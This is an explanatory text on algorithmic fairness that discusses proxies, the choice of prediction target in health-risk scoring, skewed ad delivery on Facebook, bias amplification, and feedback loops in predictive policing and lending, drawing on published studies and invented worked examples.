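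Adding features does not by itself help the disadvantaged group. The improved rule in this theorem uses group membership as well as essays. If the college read everyone's essays, ignored group membership and admitted the best 340 applicants, efficiency would rise from 0.68 to 1, but D's share would fall from 20% to 12%. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example, ranking people by their full qualifications also gives worse equity than a simple rule at some admission rates.

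They also prove that splitting cells by group makes any rule that ignores group and mixes unequal people more efficient but less equitable. Among applicants with good grades, average quality is 0.75 in A and 0.40 in D. A college that cared only about quality and did not read essays would therefore admit all 400 applicants from A first. If it did read them, knowing an applicant's group would add nothing, so simplifying the rule by ignoring essays gives the college a reason to discriminate.

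Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers used race in place of the missing record. By the same logic, if a bank deletes postcode and school, and those fields held relevant information, group membership becomes a better predictor than before, and any remaining proxies may too.

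### When blindness does harm

Including a person's group as an input can also help disadvantaged people. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a recidivism score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same age and record, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend. A model without sex as an input gives all of them a risk score of 0.46. A judge who detains everyone above 0.40 would jail all 200 women, although 140 of them would not have reoffended. A model that includes sex gives the women a score of 0.30, so the judge would release them.

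The blind score also fails calibration, because a score of 0.46 corresponds to a different frequency of reoffending for each sex. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) mentions the broader criticism that blindness may make predictions worse for every group. However, recidivism data often record arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. If police were less likely to arrest women for the same offences, part of the apparent difference in risk would be measurement error.

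The law is one reason to keep the attribute out anyway. US statutes forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age, although the list varies by statute (Stanford MS&E 125, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*). In employment, the Supreme Court explained in 2020 that the test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A hiring score that used sex to lower one applicant's rating and raise another's would fail that test, even if it were accurate.

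There are also moral objections to including sex. In the example, 400 of the men would not reoffend, but the more accurate model raises their scores from 0.46 to 0.50 because of what other men do. Kassam and Marino describe the same logic in insurance, where young men pay more even if they drive very safely. If racism had damaged Black people's health, insurers following that logic would charge them more for health insurance. If accuracy alone justified using sex in recidivism scores, it would also justify those prices, which most people would find repugnant. Anyone who accepts the scores but rejects the prices needs a further principle, such as that decision-makers may use group membership only to relieve a disadvantage.

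### What would it mean to change only race?

The Supreme Court's test and the definition of direct discrimination used so far both assume that one can imagine changing a person's sex and nothing else. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this assumption is mistaken. It discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to enter, and it vanished within departments.

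Causal modellers draw one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path from sex to admission through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, they hold department fixed and vary sex. This requires modularity, meaning that one can change one link in the diagram without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the social pattern is part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex with religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope help make Catholicism what it is, so it is unclear what "the effect of being Catholic" would mean if all such things were held fixed. Likewise, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society.

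They add an argument about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning, so this is not the wrong people object to in sex discrimination. Sex is different because of the pattern of treatment across society, which the causal modeller removes to isolate the direct effect. If they are right, the line between direct and systemic discrimination is much less sharp than it looks. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to fairness tests based on how a model would have scored the same person with a different race.

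Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experimenters can change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, without changing race itself. Similarly, a researcher could test whether buyers pay for authenticity by labelling a genuine painting as a forgery and seeing what they offer. The experiment works even though the value of authenticity is a social construct. This defence suits cases in which someone detects a person's race and reacts to it. Weinberger says that discrimination through indirect proxies is more complicated, and the bank's postcodes are such a proxy.

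Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, treat race as a cause but describe it at a higher level than the features that make it up. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. Likewise, changing race means changing some of its constituents, which may include a person's name, schooling and neighbourhood. Race and its constituents go into separate models, so there is no need to vary one while holding the other fixed. The approach requires that different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Someone must also decide which features count as constituents, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves moral judgment.

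The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that discrimination can be tested, but argue that every test depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires. These assumptions can change the result of a test on the bank's model. If group membership changes while postcode, school and purchases stay fixed, an applicant's score stays the same, because the model never received the group label. If all three features change along with group membership, the score can fall from 0.72 to 0.43.

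## What goes wrong when a model optimises the goal it was given?

Even with good records and carefully chosen features, developers must still decide what a model should predict and what counts as success. A hospital may want to help its sickest patients but have better records of spending than of sickness. If it trains a model to predict spending, the model can be accurate and still disadvantage patients on whom the health system spends too little.

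### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

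The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

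The cause was the algorithm's target, a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Better cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the health system spends $2,000 per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give $8,000 for both a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five.

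Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that fall more heavily on poorer patients, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care. They also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors perceive Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the researchers assigned them to a Black doctor. Black patients in the data also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

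### What the 46.5% figure measures

The paper's best-known result is that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result comes from a simulation that did not use a new target. The researchers compared a white patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the white patient was healthier, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

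The swaps relied on the patients' actual health in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict, which no model could have known in advance. They also moved places only from white patients to Black patients. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the gap was, not what a hospital would get by retraining the model.

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

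| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so whether it was more accurate depends on what the programme is for.

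Cost is a defensible target because these programmes exist partly to save money and insurers record costs for everyone they cover. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to compare ten widely used algorithms. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, not by reducing spending overall. A health system interested only in savings would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable costs, a target that also selects more Black patients.

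Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Diagnoses are an imperfect target too, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

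An audit that checked only whether the scores predicted cost equally well for both groups would have passed this algorithm. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more generally that auditors may certify an unequal policy if they start work after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to record who chose the target, which alternatives that person considered and why the target is a good stand-in for the social goal. Their misreading of the 46.5% does not affect this argument.

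### Learning from patients' own reports

In research on knee pain, choosing a better target revealed a need that an expert measure had missed. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, or the grade may miss some of the physical damage. Doctors developed the standard grading system decades ago in white British populations.

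To separate these explanations, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 American patients to predict the pain each patient reported. If they had trained it to predict the radiologists' grades instead, it would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists miss, much as the program at St George's reproduced the judgments of its selection panel.

They then tested the network on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

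The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise race from the X-rays and predict more pain for Black patients. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network still narrowed the gap by more than the grade did, but by much less than when it trained on an equally large, diverse set.

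These results leave more than half of the gap unexplained. The network's scores accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. In a simulation, using the network's score in place of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. The researchers had no data on how surgeons decide, so they describe this part of the analysis as speculative.

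### When one group costs more to reach

A goal can also produce unequal results when reaching one group costs more than reaching another. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It read "Information about STEM careers", and its settings made it available to all men and women over 18. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often.

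Lambrecht and Tucker found that the gap was not due to women being less interested, since women clicked on 0.167% of the advertisements they saw and men on 0.131%. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling, which suggests that the algorithm had not learned it from local attitudes to women's work.

They favour price as the explanation. Each time someone loads a page, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Separate data showed that advertisers pay more to reach women, especially at the ages where the gap was large. Shops have a good reason to pay more, because women make many household purchases and, at one online retailer, were more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an advertisement. The careers website had set the same maximum bid for both sexes,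 so it lost more of the auctions for women.

Women's higher click rate should have offset some of this. Going by the two rates above, showing the advertisement to a woman produced 27% more clicks than showing it to a man. An algorithm that only minimised the cost per click would favour men if women's attention cost over 27% more, and women if the difference were smaller.

In Becker's theory, prejudice costs an employer money, but Lambrecht and Tucker point out that women are more expensive to reach in the advertising auction, so an advertiser saves money by reaching fewer of them. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the algorithm's code would not have warned a regulator, who would have seen only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down.

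The obvious remedy was to run separate campaigns for men and women and pay more to reach the women. Facebook automatically rejected this because US federal law bars employers from aiming job advertisements at one sex.

The study had no random assignment, and Lambrecht and Tucker call it a field test instead of an experiment. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation directly by running the same Facebook advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. Only the budget changed, so a small employer could reach proportionally fewer women than a large one because it had less to spend.

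### How predicted interest skews an audience

When Facebook's auction chooses who sees an advertisement, it considers both price and how likely a particular user is to respond. To measure the effect of this, Ali and colleagues ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. One for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female, a difference that came mostly from the pictures.

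Ali and colleagues ruled out users' clicks as the cause of the difference in audiences by making the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image file still contained the original picture. When they aimed the advertisements at all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45% male for stereotypically female ones. People could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

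The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each advertisement to real vacancies. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. The advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so price alone could not explain the differences.

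Facebook did not report users' race, so Ali and colleagues estimated it. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose records include race, and built each list so that its Black and white voters lived in different areas. They could then infer race from where Facebook reported showing the advertisement. They warn that their findings concern their own advertisements, and that other advertisements for the same jobs may reach different people.

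Few people would object if an advertisement for country music albums reached mostly country fans. A skewed audience is more serious for jobs and housing. People who never see a vacancy cannot apply for it or find out that they missed it, and the employer may not know that they missed it either. Facebook had already agreed to stop advertisers from selecting users by age, gender or postcode for such advertisements, but Ali and colleagues note that this could make the problem worse, because broader audiences give Facebook's algorithm more people to choose among.

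### Rulings on Meta's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta. The cases began with experiments by the campaign group Global Witness in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, Facebook showed job advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and for preschool teachers mostly to women.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute based its ruling on Dutch equal treatment law. KVIA reports that the institute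 held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and said that Meta must revise the algorithm.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's job ads algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options (HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

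The contrast between the advertisements for mechanics and preschool teachers suggests that these cases depended on predicted interest, since price alone would push both advertisements in the same direction. Even if Meta stopped predicting interest in jobs, advertisers would still pay more for some users than for others. Ali and colleagues suggest showing job advertisements to a random sample of the chosen audience, or moving them to a separate listing service that users can search.

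### One prediction for everyone

A model can have a good target and penalise all errors equally, yet still serve a small group badly, because minimising the total error favours the majority (see the section on training data). Suppose a model must give the same prediction, p, to 100 people, and the best value is 0 for 90 of them and 10 for the other 10. The total squared error, 90p² + 10(p − 10)², is smallest at p = 1.

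The result depends on the objective as well as on the numbers of people.

| What training minimises | Prediction | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Average absolute error | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| The worse-off group's error | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose a model must make the same prediction for 100 people, and the best value is 0 for 90 of them and 10 for the other 10. Absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the best value. Minimising its average gives a prediction of 0, the majority's best value, because moving the prediction one unit towards 10 helps 10 people and harms 90 by the same amount. Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, so minimising its average moves the prediction slightly towards the minority, to 1. Minimising the worse-off group's error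 gives a prediction of 5, which makes the two groups' errors equal but raises the average squared error from 9 to 25.

The conflict in this example arises because the model must make the same prediction for everyone. A model that could tell the groups apart would predict 0 for one and 10 for the other, with no error for anyone. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves more generally that if a model is too simple to represent what is true of a subgroup, the disparity can persist however much data the model has.

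A more flexible model may still face a trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates if one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 20% for a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and 5% for everyone else. Using the best rule for each group gives an overall error rate of 6.5%. Equalising the rates would require avoidable mistakes about the majority, because no rule can bring the minority's rate below 20%. Than proves a general version of this result, which is a reason to look for more informative features before demanding equal error rates.

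Than also argues that disparities can arise even when the data are clean and a perfect rule could solve the task, because a finite sample contains few members of small groups. This argument is sound, but the theorem offered for it proves only that, for some tasks, the expected ratio between the groups' errors cannot fall below one quarter. Equal errors would give a ratio of one, so the bound alone does not rule out equality.

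### When a model must pick one answer

Having to choose a single answer can make a model exaggerate a majority, just as averaging can make it neglect a minority. Suppose two thirds of the cooking pictures in a collection show women, and a model must label each cook as a woman or a man. If the pictures give no useful evidence of the cook's gender, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" at random in two thirds of cases is right only 56% of the time, since (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The most accurate strategy therefore labels every cook a woman, even though a third of them are men.

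Evidence changes this result only if it is strong enough. Suppose each picture contains a clue, such as clothing, that points to the correct sex with probability q. The odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of a woman. If the clue points to a man, they become 2(1 − q) to q, so the model should answer "man" only if q is above two thirds. If q is 60%, the model still labels every cook a woman. If q is 80%, it follows the clue and labels 60% of the cooks as women, which is below the true share of two thirds.

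Real collections contain both easy and hard pictures. If half of the pictures show the cook clearly and half give no useful evidence, the model labels the cook as a woman in 67% of the clear pictures and 100% of the others, or 83% overall. It labels every woman correctly but mislabels half of the men.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues found an increase of this size in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). In their training images of cooking, 67% of the cooks were women. When their trained model labelled new images, it labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time. This is close to the 83% above only by coincidence, since the numbers in that example were invented, but the arithmetic leads us to expect an increase when many images are ambiguous.

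Later work suggests that amplification depends on the task. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Melissa Hall and colleagues used simple images with an artificial bias of known strength. Amplification occurred mainly when the model could recognise the group more easily than the thing it was supposed to classify. Its strength was also related to the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence and to the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training. Amplification measured once in one finished model may therefore be a poor guide to amplification in another.

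The exaggeration in the cooking example arises when the model turns a probability into a single label. A model that gave a 67% chance that the cook is a woman for each ambiguous picture would be calibrated, and its scores would preserve the proportions in the data. If a user only needs to estimate how many cooks are women, adding up the probabilities gives a better answer than counting the labels. If developers train later models on the labels, the exaggeration can carry over.

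Advertising involves a similar choice, because each space on a page goes to one advertiser. Suppose 1.1% of men and 1.0% of women would click on a job advertisement, and both cost the same to reach. If the budget is too small to reach all the men, an algorithm that maximises clicks shows the advertisement only to men, even though the click rates differ by just a tenth of a percentage point. Real auctions are less extreme because they also depend on prices and other advertisers' bids, and Ali and colleagues could not see how Facebook combined these factors.

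### Compression and privacy

Developers often change a model for reasons unrelated to fairness and judge the result by its average accuracy. Compression, for example, deletes some of the model's internal numbers, called weights, or stores them less precisely, so that the model can run cheaply or on a phone. Suppose some of the weights matter only for 1% of users, and deleting them raises those users' error rate from 10% to 40%. The overall error rate rises by just 0.3 percentage points, so a developer who accepts any increase below half a point would approve the change.

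In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compressing image classifiers left overall accuracy almost unchanged but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of images. Deleting weights did the most harm where the relevant features were rare in the training data.

Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what a system reveals. Systems often provide it by adding random noise. Suppose a bank publishes the number of borrowers in each group who repaid, and adds noise that typically shifts each number by about 10. This changes the repayment rate by about 0.1 percentage points for a group of 10,000 borrowers, but by about 10 points for a group of 100.

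When developers train a neural network with differential privacy, they usually limit how much any one example can change the model. This limit most affects unusual examples, which the model tends to get wrong and would otherwise learn a lot from. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), by Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov, found that training this way reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. In a program that classified faces by gender, the gap in accuracy between Black and white faces was larger with differential privacy than without it.

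Than also cites a result that no learning method can combine differential privacy, exact fairness and more than trivial accuracy. This does not rule out methods that come close to exact fairness. A larger sample of the small group would reduce the effect of the noise without weakening anyone's privacy. Adding less noise for that group would also make its results more accurate, but would weaken privacy for people who are often easier to identify because there are so few of them.

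## How do a model's decisions change the data it later learns from?

The bank in earlier examples trained its model once, on existing records. Developers usually retrain their models as new records arrive, and some of those records depend on the previous model's decisions. For instance, a bank that refuses a group of applicants gets no new evidence about whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Retraining can then turn a small difference between groups into a large one, even if every new record is accurate.

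### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen to help police decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known American products, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its estimate for an area is a constant background rate plus a boost for each past incident, and each boost fades with time. The algorithm uses no data on race, and The Markup (2021) reports that the company cites this as a protection against civil rights violations.

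Residents report some crimes, such as burglaries, whether or not police patrol the area. Officers have to discover others, such as drug possession, and they can do that only where they patrol. If a crime-forecasting model learns from discovered crimes, patrols in an area produce records, the records raise the forecast for that area, and the higher forecast brings more patrols.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) simulated this feedback loop in Oakland, California. They ran 2010 police records of drug crime through PredPol's published algorithm and compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated patrols found extra crime in the places they visited, the forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern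 of drug use.

One objection is that people may not use drugs where they live. HRDAG, the research group behind the simulation, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop would occur even if the estimates were wrong. But the loop depends on police finding additional crime in targeted areas and feeding it back into the model. Nobody has observed this in Oakland, where the police rejected the technology, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

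### Why a small difference grows

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime record from district A and each black ball for one from district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

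Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. The chance that the first ball added is black is 1.1 ÷ (1.0 + 1.1) = 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. If that ball is black, the chance that the next one is black rises to 54.8%, and after a second black ball it rises to 56.9%. B's higher crime rate counts twice, because it makes each visit to B more likely to find a crime, and the extra crimes recorded there lead to more visits.

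Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of black balls eventually approaches 100%. This happens slowly if the urn keeps every ball and faster if the police rely on recent records. The table shows a department that makes 1,000 patrols per round and divides them in proportion to the crimes it found in the previous round.

| Invented figures | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
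|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| Round 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| Round 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| Round 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| Round 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |
| Round 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The total number of crimes found rises from 105 to 110, so the department may think its forecasts are improving. If its only aim were to find as many crimes as possible, sending everyone to B would even be the right policy. Ensign and colleagues instead aim to give each district a share of the police equal to its share of the crime.

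When the two districts have equal crime rates, the outcome depends on chance and on the starting records. If past policing left 30 records in A and 10 in B, A's long-run share of the records varies between runs but averages 75%. More data does not correct the imbalance, because the police collect it in the same lopsided way.

The police can correct for this by discarding some records of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%. With the crime rates above, 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes and the police keep 9 records on average, while 100 patrols in B find 11 crimes and the police keep 9.9. The ratio of 1 to 1.1 matches the true crime rates. This works only if some patrols still visit both districts.

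Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the two Oakland areas with the most drug records, where estimated drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the busier one. The uncorrected urn model ended up sending all patrols there. Forecasts from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely between simulated runs, but with the correction they stayed around 56.7%.

The complete takeover depends on the police learning only from crimes they discover. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the urn formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, slightly above its true share of 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues warn that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, which could make their correction fail.

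### A field trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for racial bias in a real deployment of predictive policing. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, officers received a daily map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm chose the areas on 249 days and a human analyst chose them on 261 days, in random order. The officers did not know which map they had.

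The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Southwest's target areas had 102 arrests on analyst days and 208 on algorithm days, but the algorithm had picked areas with about twice as much reported crime. The rate of arrests per reported crime was almost the same, at 10.3% and 10.7%.

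This is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested. The evidence is weaker for the target areas themselves. In Southwest's target areas, the Black share of arrests was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The difference was not statistically significant, but these figures include only six white people for each kind of day, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

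The trial was also a poor test of the feedback loop. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which depend much less on patrols than drug arrests do. Both kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so a gradual distortion of the records could have affected both and left no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches, and could not tell whether arrests were biased to begin with. They write that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or focus on crimes that police have discretion to pursue. They disclose in the published version that two of them co-founded PredPol and are directors of the company.

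### Users who leave

A group can also shrink in the data because its members stop using a product. Suppose a company can tune its speech recogniser to only one of two accents, and chooses the one with more users. Accent A has 1,010 users and accent B has 990. In each round, 90% of well-served users and 50% of badly served users stay, and 100 new people with each accent join. The number of A users hardly changes, but the number of B users falls to 595, then 398, then 299, and settles near 200. By then the data seem to justify the company's choice, although the original difference was only 20 people.

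Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analyse this process mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. If training minimises average absolute error, as in the previous section's table, an even split between two groups is never stable. With squared error, the split may be stable, depending on how sharply users react to mistakes. In one simulation, a classifier began about equally accurate for two equal-sized groups, but after about 300 rounds its accuracy for one group was falling rapidly in most runs.

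Hashimoto and colleagues also asked paid workers to type tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system. Among those typing African-American English, about 70% said they would keep using an ordinary system, compared with 85% for one trained to give more weight to examples it handled badly. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change, so nobody in the study abandoned a product. The loop also requires that people can leave, and they rarely can when the system is used by a court or a welfare office.

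### Loans that change the borrower

In the loops described so far, a model's decisions change the records but not the underlying crime rates or accents. A loan, however, can change the person who receives it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether rules meant to help a disadvantaged group raise or lower its average credit score after one round of lending.

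Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank from earlier sections earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it expects to profit only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Of the 600 group B applicants in the table, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 300 have a 50% chance.

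| Invented figures: who gets a loan | Loans | Change in group's average score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a 90% chance | 100 | +8.8 | $50,000 |
| Those with a 75% or 90% chance | 300 | +15.0 | $0 |
| Everyone | 600 | −3.8 | −$450,000 |

A rule that the bank must lend to the same share of each group could raise or lower group B's average score. If the bank lends to half of group A, it must also lend to half of group B, whose average score then rises by more than it would without the rule. If group A is large and nearly all its members are good borrowers, the bank may prefer to lend to nearly everyone in B rather than give up profitable loans in A. The extra loans then lower B's average score.

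Liu and colleagues also study a rule that requires the bank to lend to the same share of eventual repayers in each group. This rule can avoid harm that equal lending rates would cause, but it sometimes leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule. If the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, both rules cause harm in fewer situations.

These results depend on how much a default hurts the borrower compared with the bank. In both the example and the model, a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit the bank than to benefit the borrower, which is why profit-seeking alone never lowers the average score. The model also assumes that a refusal is harmless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that Liu and colleagues assume the exact link between a decision and its later effect is known, and proposes a method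 that instead uses past observations of these effects.

A fairer policy may even benefit the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, 2026) simulated two rounds of lending with US credit score data. They used the same gains and losses as in the example above, plus a loss of 50 points for a refusal. Lowering the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 cost the lender money at first but reduced its losses in the next round. Applicants just below the original cutoff cost little to accept, and those who repay become better customers. This result assumes that when a repaid loan raises a person's score, their ability to repay has really improved.

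The choice of performance measure can hide harm. In another simulation, repaying added nothing to a score, but defaulting still removed 150 points. As the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, their average chance of repaying fell. Yet the lender's accuracy improved in the next round, because more of them were now such poor risks that refusing them was correct.

### People who expect to be misjudged

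People may also change their behaviour before anyone makes a decision about them. For example, they may acquire fewer skills if they expect employers to think little of them. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury build on Kenneth Arrow's work on statistical discrimination to show how this can lead two initially identical groups to differ.

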